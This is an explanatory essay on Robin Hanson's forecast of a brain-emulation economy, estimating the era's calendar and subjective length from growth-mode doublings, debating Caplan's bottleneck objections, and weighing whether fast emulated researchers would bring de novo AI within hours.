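# How long a brief era of brain emulations would last for the minds living in it

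## What does it mean to say that a two-year era could last centuries?

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has built one yet. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has spent decades working out what would happen if such models, which he calls "ems", became cheap. He expects an economy run by ems to last perhaps a year or two by ordinary clocks before something else replaces it. A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a biological brain, so ems would experience those two years as many centuries.

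### Emulations and the economy they would run

Building an emulation requires no theory of how intelligence works. As Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, laid out the procedure, researchers would first learn to model the brain's small parts, such as synapses or single cells: given a part's present state and the signals reaching it, what state does it go into next? They would then take a real brain apart, record each part with its state and its connections, and load the whole network into a computer. If the model of each part is good enough, the assembled model should respond to inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original person. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, provided she understands the language. De novo AI, meaning AI that people engineer or train rather than copy from a brain, is more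 like writing the program again from scratch. (Hanson's name for it is "usual AI".)

Once a mind is software, anyone with spare hardware and access to the file can copy it, including its memories and habits. The copy diverges from the original only from that moment on. A faster computer steps the model through the same sequence of brain states in less time, so an emulation can do a day's thinking in less than a day. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) takes the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, over a range that probably reaches at least a million times above and below the human rate. He calls an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed a "kilo-em".

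Most of Hanson's scenario follows from copying. An employer can train one excellent emulation and copy it a million times, so skilled labour stops being scarce, and competition pushes almost all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. Biological humans can no longer earn wages. They live on their investments, which grow with the economy. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), pictured them as "a sort of doddering Neanderthal aristocracy". In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred humans, and most would be "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. Emulations crowd into a few hot, dense cities and spend most of their time working, usually in virtual offices.

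All of this depends on emulations arriving before de novo AI reaches human level, which Alexander doubted. In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without assuming they do.

### Calendar time and subjective time

Calendar time is time as ordinary clocks measure it. Speedup is the number of times faster than a biological brain an emulation runs. Subjective time is the product of the two:

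subjective time = calendar time × speedup

At the speed Hanson thinks typical, the conversion goes like this:

| Calendar time | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | about 17 hours |
| 1 hour | about 42 days |
| 1 day | about 2.7 years |
| 1 month | about 83 years |
| 2 years | 2,000 years |

A subjective year, in this sense, is the amount of mental activity an ordinary brain gets through in a year. Multiplying calendar years by an emulation's speed relative to an ordinary brain gives the number of subjective years, but it doesn't settle how long those years feel to the emulation.

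Published summaries of the scenario imply different speedups. In Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), most emulations live through a thousand years in two human years, which implies a speedup of 500. Alexander writes of "subjective millennia" in one to two years, which is closer to a speedup of 1,000.

Speed and copying both multiply experience and are easy to confuse. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed lives through 2.7 years in one calendar day. If a thousand copies run at ordinary speed for that day, their combined experience is also 2.7 years, but each copy lives through only one day.

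The claim that the era lasts centuries refers to its serial length, which is the number of subjective years one mind would live through if it ran at the typical speed, without a break, from the start of the era to the end. The total experience of all minds would be vastly larger, since Alexander's summary puts the population in the trillions within a few years of the first emulations. Very few emulations would live through the full serial length, though. Hanson expects a useful career of perhaps a subjective century, followed by retirement at a slower speed.

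### From uploads to *The Age of Em*

The idea predates the numbers now attached to it. Hans Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace*, from about 1992, discussed how computational speedups would affect experience, and called the effect paradoxical because at first glance there seems to be none. Hanson's 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy* called emulations "uploads" and contained much of the later scenario, including the arrival of uploads before AI and the collapse in wages.

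Hanson's essay estimates a speedup by assuming that running a brain takes 10^15 instructions per second and that uploads could use the nanomechanical computers Eric Drexler described in *Nanosystems*. On those assumptions, a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could hold a brain fast enough to keep up with body motions some 260 times faster than ours. Uploads who wanted familiar surroundings might live under an artificial sun that rose and set 260 times a day.

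In Hanson's 1994 essay, the upload era would end when human-level AI arrived at competitive hardware costs, or when people learned enough about the brain's high-level organisation to merge copies or split off parts of minds. Until then, he wrote, the era "may last a long time, at least subjectively". He gave no figure for its subjective length, and the essay has no estimate of the calendar length from which to calculate one. At 260 times human speed, two calendar years would come to 520 subjective years.

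Hanson returned to the subject in "Emulations Go Foom", part of a debate on AI takeoff, and in his book *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018). The book describes an era lasting a year or two, in which the economy doubles in less than a month and emulations typically run at 1,000 times human speed.

Hanson has also stated the forecast in a way that depends less on emulations. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition to an economy that doubles every few months or faster, most likely because of AI, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations, but perhaps also in more alien forms". He thinks another transition might plausibly follow within a year or two.

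### The objection and Hanson's reply

Some readers found the book too weird, while others thought it wasn't weird enough. The second group most often complained that de novo AI would arrive a few hours after the first emulations, making the era too short to be worth considering. They reasoned that a huge number of copied, sped-up researchers would finish the remaining work on AI almost at once.

Hanson answers in "Researcher Returns Diminish", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The post carries no date, but since it responds to reactions to the book it can hardly be much older than the 2016 edition. Its argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

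1. The emulation economy doubles about once a month, or faster. (Hanson gets this from how quickly factories can duplicate themselves and from the trend across earlier eras.)
2. About ten doublings separate the first emulations from human-level de novo AI, if AI keeps advancing at its past pace relative to the rest of the economy.
3. Typical emulations run fast enough to fit a career of a subjective century or more into one doubling, so that what they learned early on stays useful until they retire.
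4. So the era lasts about ten calendar months and holds at least ten subjective centuries.

That, in the words of the Overcoming Bias post, is "plenty of time for lots of cultural and social change".

The ten-century estimate does not depend on the premise that the economy doubles every month. Let N be the number of doublings, T the doubling time and s the speedup. The era lasts N × T by the calendar, and its serial length is N × T × s. Under the premise about careers, s × T is at least 100 years, so the serial length is at least N × 100 years, whatever the doubling time. If the economy doubled every week, ten doublings would take ten weeks and the emulations would need to run about 5,200 times faster than people, but the serial length would still be at least ten centuries. To challenge the estimate, a critic would have to dispute the number of doublings or the link between speed and careers.

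That link holds only if emulations can always speed up to match the economy. If something held their typical speed at 1,000 times human speed, weekly doublings would give an era of about 190 subjective years, and growth that was too fast would make the era short for everyone in it. Hanson's round numbers are also slightly inconsistent, since fitting a century into a month takes a speedup of 1,200, and at 1,000 the ten months come to about 830 subjective years. The discrepancy is small for an argument that aims only at the right order of magnitude.

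The number of doublings matters much more, and Overcoming Bias suggests it could be half or twice as large. If emulations made AI research advance twice as fast as other innovation, there would be five doublings, lasting five centuries. If half of the economy's growth came from making more emulations, there would be twenty.

The post's ten months and the book's "year or two" also come from separate calculations. The post's estimate depends on how much AI research remains to be done when emulations arrive, while the book extrapolates from the foraging, farming and industrial eras. The two estimates roughly agree, but multiplying the book's two years by 1,000 to get 2,000 subjective years is a different argument from the post's.

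### Length, moral weight and historical significance

If the ten-century figure is right, the era is long for an emulation running at the typical speed, but not for everyone alive at the time. An emulation that retired to one-thousandth of human speed would experience the two calendar years as less than 18 hours. Biological humans would experience them as two years. When a critic suggested in an Econlib (2016) exchange that an even-handed book would give half its pages to humans, Hanson replied that "very little happens to biological humans during the em era", so equal emphasis would have made for a very short book.

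The claim that the era matters morally needs premises that the argument about doublings does not contain. One is that emulations have experiences at all. In 1994 Hanson granted that some people would doubt this, and answered only that an upload must act as if it feels, so many people would believe it does. The critic at Econlib complained that Hanson was too wedded to a philosophical position to feign agnosticism about it. Hanson treated this as a complaint about language, and said he uses the ordinary words for people because no other words would make a readable book. That is a fair defence of the prose, but it does not answer the philosophical doubt. A second premise is that a year of experience counts for as much when it takes less than nine hours of calendar time as when it takes a year. Anyone adding up the era's moral importance would presumably care about total experience, which depends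 on how many minds there are as well as how fast they run.

Historical significance is also different from length, since a thousand years can pass without much changing. Hanson tends to infer one directly from the other. The 1994 essay predicts that fast uploads will tell history from their own point of view, recording wars, revolutions and discoveries and caring little "about how many times the earth spins". Having centuries available is a reason to expect such events, but whether they happen depends on what the emulations do with that time, and on how much of it has to wait for things that do not speed up.

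To answer the "few hours" objection, Hanson only needs to show that the era is worth studying, and part of his case doesn't depend on subjective time. He argues that whatever comes after the emulations will grow out of their world, so understanding that world should help in understanding what follows. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) gives Hanson only about a 15% chance of being basically right about the timing of de novo AI, but still considers his book valuable if emulations dominate for even one subjective decade. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective decade takes less than four calendar days.

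## Why would the era last only a year or two?

The book's "year or two" is the time the emulation economy takes to double, multiplied by the number of times it doubles before something else replaces it. Hanson settles on a doubling time of one month, in a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in his Econlib criticism of the book. By Hanson's figures the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so he is forecasting growth 180 times faster, enough to multiply output by about 4,000 in a year. His reasons are that factories can already reproduce their own equipment quickly, and that past growth eras suggest a jump of about this size.

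### Labour from factories

A factory can make machines much faster than a family can raise workers. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates that factories can double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. The economy doesn't grow at that pace because extra machines are of little use without people to run them. Most growth has to come from inventing better machines, which is slow. Emulations would remove this limit, since a new worker would be a computer plus a copied file, and factories can make computers.

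The growth theory behind this is short. Economists often write output as

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is about one third. With L fixed, doubling K raises output by only 26%. If factories also make L, in step with K, then output becomes proportional to capital, and the formula shrinks to Y = AK, which economists call the AK model. Suppose the economy reinvests a share s of its output and capital wears out at rate δ. Capital then grows at the rate sA − δ and doubles in a time of ln 2 / (sA − δ). Nothing in the formula slows growth down as the economy gets bigger.

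Doubling every month requires sA − δ to be about 8.3 per year, so each dollar of capital has to yield more than eight dollars of new capital annually. In a rich country today, a dollar of capital supports well under a dollar of output a year, partly because capital includes houses, roads and power lines as well as factory machines. Monthly doubling is possible in theory, but estimating the actual doubling time requires evidence about factories.

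In the book passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson's evidence is a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, the printer could reproduce itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need five weeks. He concludes that today's manufacturing technology could replicate itself in a few weeks to a few months. This is thin evidence for a whole economy because Hanson assumes a time for the missing parts, which are presumably the harder ones to make, such as motors and electronics. The calculation also leaves out the mines, power stations and chip plants that supply the printer.

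In an earlier IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson puts less weight on factories and gives three reasons why machine workers would speed up growth. Making and retiring workers as needed could double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so a workforce of computers would get cheaper at that faster rate. And a bigger, faster-growing computer sector would attract more research, which would improve computers faster still. The first effect alone would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between four and seven, so computing would have to provide most of the speedup needed to reach a doubling time of one month.

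### The sequence of growth eras

The historical argument goes back to Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He looked for a simple curve that would fit two million years of estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce. The estimates came mostly from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred early output from population by assuming that people lived near subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer population estimates, which gave him 54 data points.

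He first tried adding several exponentials together. Each one grows at its own constant rate, and a fast one that starts out tiny eventually outgrows the others and sets the pace for the whole economy. Four exponentials fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%. One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious historical meaning and seemed to be there only to smooth out the Industrial Revolution. He then replaced the simple sum with a formula in which an extra parameter sets how abruptly one mode of growth gives way to the next. This version, which he preferred, needed only three exponentials and had an average error of 1.7%:

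| Era | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Growth rate compared with the era before | Doublings of world product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times faster | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times faster | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times faster | more than 9.2 |

The "era before" foraging is the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. The industrial doubling time is 6.3 years, while the economy we observe doubles every 15. In this version, the change from farming to industry is so gradual that the industrial mode doesn't overtake the farming mode until 2020, so the observed 15 years is a blend of the two.

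Hanson projected the next era by dividing 6.3 years by each of the past jumps, which gave 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision depends on which curve Hanson used. The sum of four exponentials fits the same data almost as well, but with that curve the same procedure gives anything from two and a half weeks to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a mailing-list message from the June before the paper, gave the range as one month to four years. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson (2000) says only that the data "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days rather than years.

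His later summaries seem to contain a slip. IEEE Spectrum applies past jumps of between 60-fold and 250-fold to a 15-year doubling time and arrives at "a week to a month". But 15 years divided by 250 is three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. Getting roughly a week to a month requires starting from 6.3 years. The book repeats the range and calls the method a weak clue, though one of the few concrete ones available.

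### From doublings to a duration

To get a length for the era, Hanson counts how often the economy doubled in each past era and assumes a similar count for the next. IEEE Spectrum gives nine doublings for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry. For farming the arithmetic is easy to check: about 6,900 years divided by 909 is 7.6. If brain growth counts as an era too, it had 16 doublings. The length of the next era is then the count times the new doubling time:

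| Doubling time | 7 doublings | 10 doublings | 16 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | 3 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 1 month | 7 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 3 months | 21 months | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| 1 year | 7 years | 10 years | 16 years |

With Hanson's chosen doubling time of one month, the pattern of the three human eras implies that the era would last seven to ten months. A year or two would take 12 to 24 doublings, so the book's estimate is longer than its own method implies. It is still the right order of magnitude, which is all Hanson claims.

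Hanson suggests two possible reasons why eras might last for a similar number of doublings rather than a similar number of years. A new mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size or density, or people in a larger economy may make more attempts to find one. Either would tie the end of an era to how much the economy has grown, but neither explains why each threshold should be a few hundred times higher than the last.

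The extrapolation also doesn't include a cause for the end of the emulation era. In Hanson's talk on the book, monthly doubling continues until "plausibly, something else would happen". De novo AI is the obvious candidate. If no faster growth mode existed, growth would eventually reach physical limits and slow down, but emulations might go on running the economy for a long time afterwards. The short duration therefore depends on a second revolution following the emulation one.

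### How far to trust the pattern

Only two human eras have run from beginning to end. The brain era adds a third case, but Hanson grants that brain growth isn't obviously growth in world product. For the whole period before 10,000 BC, he used only two population estimates, about ten thousand people at two million BC and half a million at about 750,000 BC. A smooth exponential fitted to so few points is little evidence of how growth went between them. For both figures, he relied on a paper on human evolution by John Hawks and his colleagues, who said only that they could not reject exponential growth. An analysis of long-run growth published by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, credits Hanson as the first to study output over such a span, but questions how anyone knows what people produced in 5000 BCE.

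Hanson did test the method himself, using only data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the arrival of industry at 2060 instead of 2020. That version got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, and he concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates.

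The preferred version does badly when tested against the years since then. When two modes are equal in size, the formula makes the economy's growth rate the average of theirs. For 2020, that average is about 5.5% a year, which doubles the economy every 12.5 years. The world economy has lately grown at about 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. The acceleration that the 6.3-year figure requires hasn't happened, and without that figure the projection moves from weeks toward months.

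The doubling count also has a problem with dates. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the brain era did, the next era would begin in the 2070s. Hanson says the transition is overdue, but industry, the one era we can measure well, could also have already broken the pattern.

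Other curves fit the history too. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, treats it as undisputed that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before, but leaves open whether this reflects a new mode or continuous acceleration. Hanson compared his modes with a simple hyperbola, which represents continuous acceleration, and found an average error of 10%. That comparison favors the modes because his curves have eight adjustable numbers, while the hyperbola has two or three.

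A newer challenge is that growth within an era may not be exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not explain, rises by steady amounts rather than steady percentages. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) had earlier described growth in the distant past as a series of straight lines that steepened around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If so, innovation does not naturally produce steady doubling, which somewhat weakens the case for counting doublings. The factory argument is less affected, because most growth in an AK economy comes from adding capital and workers.

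### Why faster minds would not drive the growth

Hanson attributes the emulation economy's faster growth to stronger competition, to computers mattering more, and above all to factories making labour as fast as they make other capital. Typical emulations also run a thousand times faster than people, but he lists the idea that this explains the faster growth among common myths.

Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, which explains most of this. One kilo-em would then use as much hardware as a thousand emulations at human speed and do about the same amount of work. The stock of hardware therefore limits the total amount of thinking, whether it is done by a few fast minds or many slow ones. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson applies this to a million researchers, each running a million times faster than people. They would do as much work as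 a trillion ordinary humans, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them.

Faster research also produces less innovation than one might expect. Hanson says that most innovation comes from outside formal research, and that when economists have measured the effect of adding researchers, progress has grown roughly with the square root of their number. At that rate, a hundred times as many researchers would make ten times the progress. Some steps, such as curing concrete or running a long experiment, also take a fixed amount of time.

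Managers and programmers run fast in Hanson's scenario because a fast mind can coordinate more tasks. But the doubling time would be about the same if every emulation ran at human speed, so the estimate of the era's calendar length doesn't depend on the estimate of how fast emulations think.

### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan called monthly doubling the "single craziest claim" in Hanson's book. He grants that the 3D-printer argument has some surface appeal, but writes at Econlib that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such growth, and that zoning alone could be enough. Hanson can reply that the emulation economy will start wherever the rules favour it most, but Caplan thinks even the friendliest governments keep plenty of hurdles, especially for a technology that threatens those in power. He also argues that natural resources and good locations would run short, and that if emulations were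 bad at just one crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual pace. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate, and in a later Econlib summary he said the world economy will never double in a year, "much less monthly".

In an exchange that Caplan published at Econlib, Hanson answered that the same argument would have ruled out farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both until people overcame them. He added that the first city or nation to remove the obstacles might quickly dominate the world, which gives each a strong motive to try. In *Caplan Debate Status* he notes that Caplan seems to accept what standard growth models imply about labour made in factories, and that growth has twice sped up more than fifty-fold within the time the old economy took to double.

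Caplan replied that monthly doubling requires people to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since each month brings twice the construction, mining and permitting of the month before. He put the chance of monthly doubling, given emulations, at one in a million or less, and predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

Odds of one in a million are hard to defend, because by Hanson's count the human economy has doubled about 26 times and its growth rate has made two enormous jumps along the way. But neither jump took growth anywhere near monthly doubling, and both took several human generations, so laws, courts and habits had time to adjust. A commenter at Econlib suggested that emulations wouldn't need as long, because they would conduct their politics and organisation at high speed too. That would speed up decisions that emulations make for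 themselves, but not those that need the agreement of a biological landowner or government.

In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, questioned Caplan's weaker claim, that output could never double even in a year. He asked what bottleneck no amount of technological advance could double within a year. He pointed to Drexler's work on molecular nanotechnology, and to advanced protein biotechnology, as ways to build much faster. No reply from Caplan appears in the thread. Growth depends on the slowest input that producers cannot do without or replace. Caplan never says which input that is, so a list of hundreds of possible bottlenecks doesn't answer the question.

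Caplan still doubts that any one technology will raise growth by even one percentage point. *Could AI accelerate economic growth?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him saying this while conceding that technology had moved ten times faster in the previous year than he expected.

### How fast could automated industry copy itself?

Recent work on AI and growth is relevant to this dispute because it also assumes that machines can do nearly all human work. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* explains that growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute well for labour, because more capital then produces more output, which pays for more capital. "Explosive" means growth above 30% a year. At 30%, the economy doubles in about 2.6 years, so a model can predict explosive growth and still fall far short of Hanson's doubling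 time of a month.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that these results depend on an exact parameter value. If output is A K^α, where K now includes the digital workers, growth at a constant rate requires α to be exactly 1. If α is even slightly lower, diminishing returns set in and the explosion eventually dies out.

The objection is correct about the long run, but the emulation era might last for only ten doublings. With α = 0.9, no wear, and an initial doubling time of one month, ten doublings take about 14 months instead of ten. With α = 0.5, they take more than six years. Mild diminishing returns would therefore hardly change Hanson's estimate. Overturning it would take strong ones, which Caplan's bottlenecks might produce.

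The more direct evidence is about physical production. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years because workers are more productive, organisations are better run and more people do manual work. In the second, robots take over the labour and build more robots. In the third, nanotechnology might shorten doubling times to days or weeks. For robots built with current physical technology, *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates an initial doubling time of about a year, and closer to a year than to a month. The most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years.

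*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a separate series of posts, estimates how fast the economy could grow if it kept current production methods but ran its equipment for more hours. If every plant were staffed around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic pauses for maintenance and cooling, the economy would double in about ten months. If every plant ran nonstop, it would double in six months. A fully automated economy's doubling time would probably fall between the two.

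If these estimates are roughly right, six to twelve months is fast enough to refute Caplan's "never". But it is also six to twelve times as long as Hanson's month, and even the six-month figure assumes that nothing ever stops for repairs. I think Hanson's estimate from 3D printers is wrong because it treats a fast machine as representative of the economy, when the slow parts set the pace.

Better technology could shorten the time, but energy sets a lower limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy needed to build another like it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot keep growing faster than the panels can supply the energy to build more panels, even if nothing else limits growth.

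The buyers in an emulation economy are mostly emulations, and Hanson wrote in the comments at Econlib that they would mainly consume what they need to exist: computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication. This addresses some readers' doubt that anybody would want so much output, such as that of a commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* who wondered who would be buying a car every other day. It also means that the important bottlenecks for emulations would be in areas like chip plants and power supply, and that slow growth in haircuts or hospital care would matter little to them.

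If each doubling took about a year, ten would take a decade, but the pace would probably quicken as production methods improved. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take about four and a half years, and the first three take more than half of that time.

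## Would de novo AI end the era within hours?

Hanson doesn't think de novo AI would end the era within hours, because he estimates that the economy would double about ten times between the first emulations and human-level de novo AI. Critics who expect the era to last only hours think that fast, copied emulated researchers could develop such AI without waiting for the economy to grow.

### Counting the doublings

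Hanson has informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields have come in 20 years. According to Slate Star Codex, they estimate 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability. At that rate, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years, and Hanson uses three centuries as his example. An economy that doubles every 15 years doubles 20 times in three centuries. If emulations arrive halfway through that period, ten doublings remain, which take ten months in an economy that doubles monthly.

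The conversion from years to doublings relies on Hanson's assumption that innovation in different fields keeps the same relative pace. He also thinks the economy grows mainly because people innovate, so AI research advances a fixed distance with each doubling of the economy, however quickly the doublings come. On these assumptions, emulations bring de novo AI forward from 150 years to ten months and speed up everything else by the same factor.

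On this reasoning, the count depends only on the gap between two dates: when emulations arrive, and when de novo AI would have arrived if the economy had kept its present pace. Every 15 years of gap adds one doubling. Hanson's rough guess for emulations is a century, which is earlier than the halfway point in his example:

| Time to human-level de novo AI at the present pace | Doublings left if emulations take 100 years | Doublings left if emulations take 150 years |
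| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 years | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 300 years | 13.3 | 10 |
| 400 years | 20 | 16.7 |

With Hanson's two adjustments, the era lasts D / (r × g) doublings, where D is the number of doublings' worth of innovation still needed, r is the pace of AI research relative to other innovation, and g is the share of economic growth that comes from innovation. With D = 10, doubling r gives the five doublings mentioned earlier, halving g gives the twenty, and doing both gives ten.

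Hanson doubts that r would reach two. Emulations would let researchers inspect working brains and experiment on them, but he compares this to learning to program by reading other people's tangled machine code. He is more confident that g would fall, because an emulation economy can grow by making more emulations. This kind of growth has physical limits. In the twenty-doubling case, ten of the doublings come from physical expansion, which multiplies the economy's hardware by about a thousand. Humanity now uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and a thousand times that is more than a tenth of the sunlight reaching the Earth. If innovation supplied only a quarter of growth, the economy would need forty doublings, thirty of them physical, and would reach the Earth's limits long before completing them.

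It also matters when the ten doublings start. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a summary in which Hanson expects the change to faster growth to take roughly a decade, after which the economy doubles every few months. If growth speeds up by the same percentage each year until the economy doubles every three months, the economy will double nearly ten times during that decade. If the decade begins with the first emulations, de novo AI arrives about when the emulation economy reaches full speed.

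### A million fast researchers

Hanson himself gives the strongest numbers for this objection. He supposes that AI research has so far had about a thousand researchers of average quality at a time. Emulations could supply a million researchers, each a hundred times as productive as the average and running a million times faster than a person. Research would then go 10^6 × 10^6 × 100 / 1,000 = 10^11 times faster. If human-level AI would otherwise take three centuries, or about 9.5 billion seconds, it would then take a tenth of a second. Whoever reached it first would gain enough to justify the expense.

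He replies first that nobody could afford the equivalent of a trillion researchers until the economy had grown a great deal. This rules out the estimate of a tenth of a second, but a critic could still argue for a month. To finish 150 years of research in a month, the field would have to progress 1,800 times faster than before. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, that would take 1.8 million of them, or 1,800 kilo-ems. An economy with a billion emulated workers could easily spare that many.

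So the argument turns on whether progress is proportional to the number of researchers or, as Hanson thinks, to something more like its square root. The difference is enormous. This table shows how long 150 years of AI research would take under each rule, starting from his baseline of a thousand researchers:

| Researchers, in human-speed equivalents | Progress proportional to researchers | Progress proportional to the square root |
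| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 55 days | 4.7 years |
| 32 million | 1.7 days | 10 months |
| 1 billion | 1.3 hours | 55 days |
| 1 trillion | 5 seconds | 1.7 days |

Under the square-root rule, the era lasts Hanson's ten months only if the emulation economy puts about 32 million researchers on the problem. With a billion, it lasts less than two doublings. A large enough reward could attract a billion, particularly once the population is in the trillions. The rule may also be wrong at this scale, in either direction, since nobody has seen a field grow a millionfold.

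Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, checked the source that Hanson's book cites for diminishing returns to research and found a paper on crop productivity and government funding of agricultural research. He adds that private research spending usually shows larger effects than public spending. Hanson also argues that if progress were proportional to formal research, countries that spend more on it should grow much faster, and they don't. But a discovery made in one country soon helps the others, so comparing countries understates the effect of research on the world as a whole. Hanson's better argument is that innovation also comes from outside formal research, as people use things, fix what goes wrong and borrow ideas from other fields, and more AI researchers would not supply this kind of innovation.

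The square-root evidence comes from adding researchers, and it doesn't clearly apply to speeding them up. A thousand people working side by side duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results, while a group that thinks a thousand times faster gets through a thousand years of consecutive work in a year. Experiments would slow the fast group down, though. AI researchers train and test their systems on computers, which wouldn't speed up along with the researchers. A month-long training run would keep a kilo-em waiting 83 subjective years, and the researchers would be competing with their own experiments for hardware.

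Hanson also replies that fast minds would speed up every field except those where physical processes set the pace. If there are few such fields, AI research can't get far ahead of the rest. But the estimates of robot production in the previous section suggest that physical processes would limit the economy to one doubling every six to twelve months. Suppose AI research moves as fast as it would if the economy doubled every month, while factories allow only one doubling a year. The remaining AI research would take ten months, and the economy wouldn't double even once in that time. So anyone who agrees with Caplan about bottlenecks has reason to doubt the count of ten doublings, unless the same bottlenecks slow AI research.

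Hanson also disputes the claim that each researcher would be a hundred times better than average. Some scientists do publish vastly more than others, but part of that is luck, and copies of a star researcher assigned to other problems would not all do as well. He is probably right, although employers in his scenario could train many emulations and copy the ones that learned best. The copies would inherit whatever part of that performance came from skill. In any case, dropping the factor of a hundred only raises the estimate from a tenth of a second to ten seconds.

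### The exchange with Carl Shulman

Hanson had already addressed this objection eight years before the book, in *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), which described how emulations might reach the market. Once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. The winner would be at most about a year ahead of its rivals. It would cut the cost of running an emulation by several orders of magnitude, mostly through many small improvements, and start selling. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product. Growth would then speed up and settle at a new rate.

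Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asked in the comments where hand-coded AI fit in. He imagined someone who could study the field for a hundred years in eight hours and then split into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a person. He asked whether those copies could really fail to build superhuman AI in a month. They would do about 83 million years of work in that time, more than 500 times what a thousand researchers do in 150 years. Under the square-root rule, they would make 83 years' worth of progress, a little over half of what Hanson's example leaves to be done. At that rate, they would need about two months to finish.

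Hanson didn't address the calculation. He replied that his scenario assumed emulations without other forms of machine intelligence, and that comparing it with other scenarios would need other posts.

Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, set out the feedback he had in mind on the same day. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire, the project can put emulations to work on making emulations cheaper. Let s be the researcher-years spent so far on improving the design, h the project's hardware, and e the number of researchers it can run on one unit of hardware. Then

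ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman didn't specify e(s). A simple choice is e = k·s^β, where β measures how strongly efficiency responds to accumulated research. If β = 1, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If β is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If β is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In practice, progress would accelerate until it reached some physical limit.

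In this version of Shulman's model, ten times the hardware makes the same curve unfold ten times faster, rather than bringing the immediate explosion he described. A project that moved from a few thousand human engineers to millions of emulated ones would still compress years of progress into days, if the added engineers were as useful as the first few thousand. Hanson expected gains to come easily at first and become much harder soon after, which amounts to a drop in β.

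Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make an emulation thousands of times more efficient without understanding the brain well enough to write an AI from scratch. If he is right, efficient emulations and de novo AI require the same knowledge, so any era between them would be short. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably include far more biological detail than they needed. Engineers could keep removing detail, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane, without a theory of how it thinks. This is a good answer for gains that come from removing unnecessary detail, but not for gains that require reorganising the mind.

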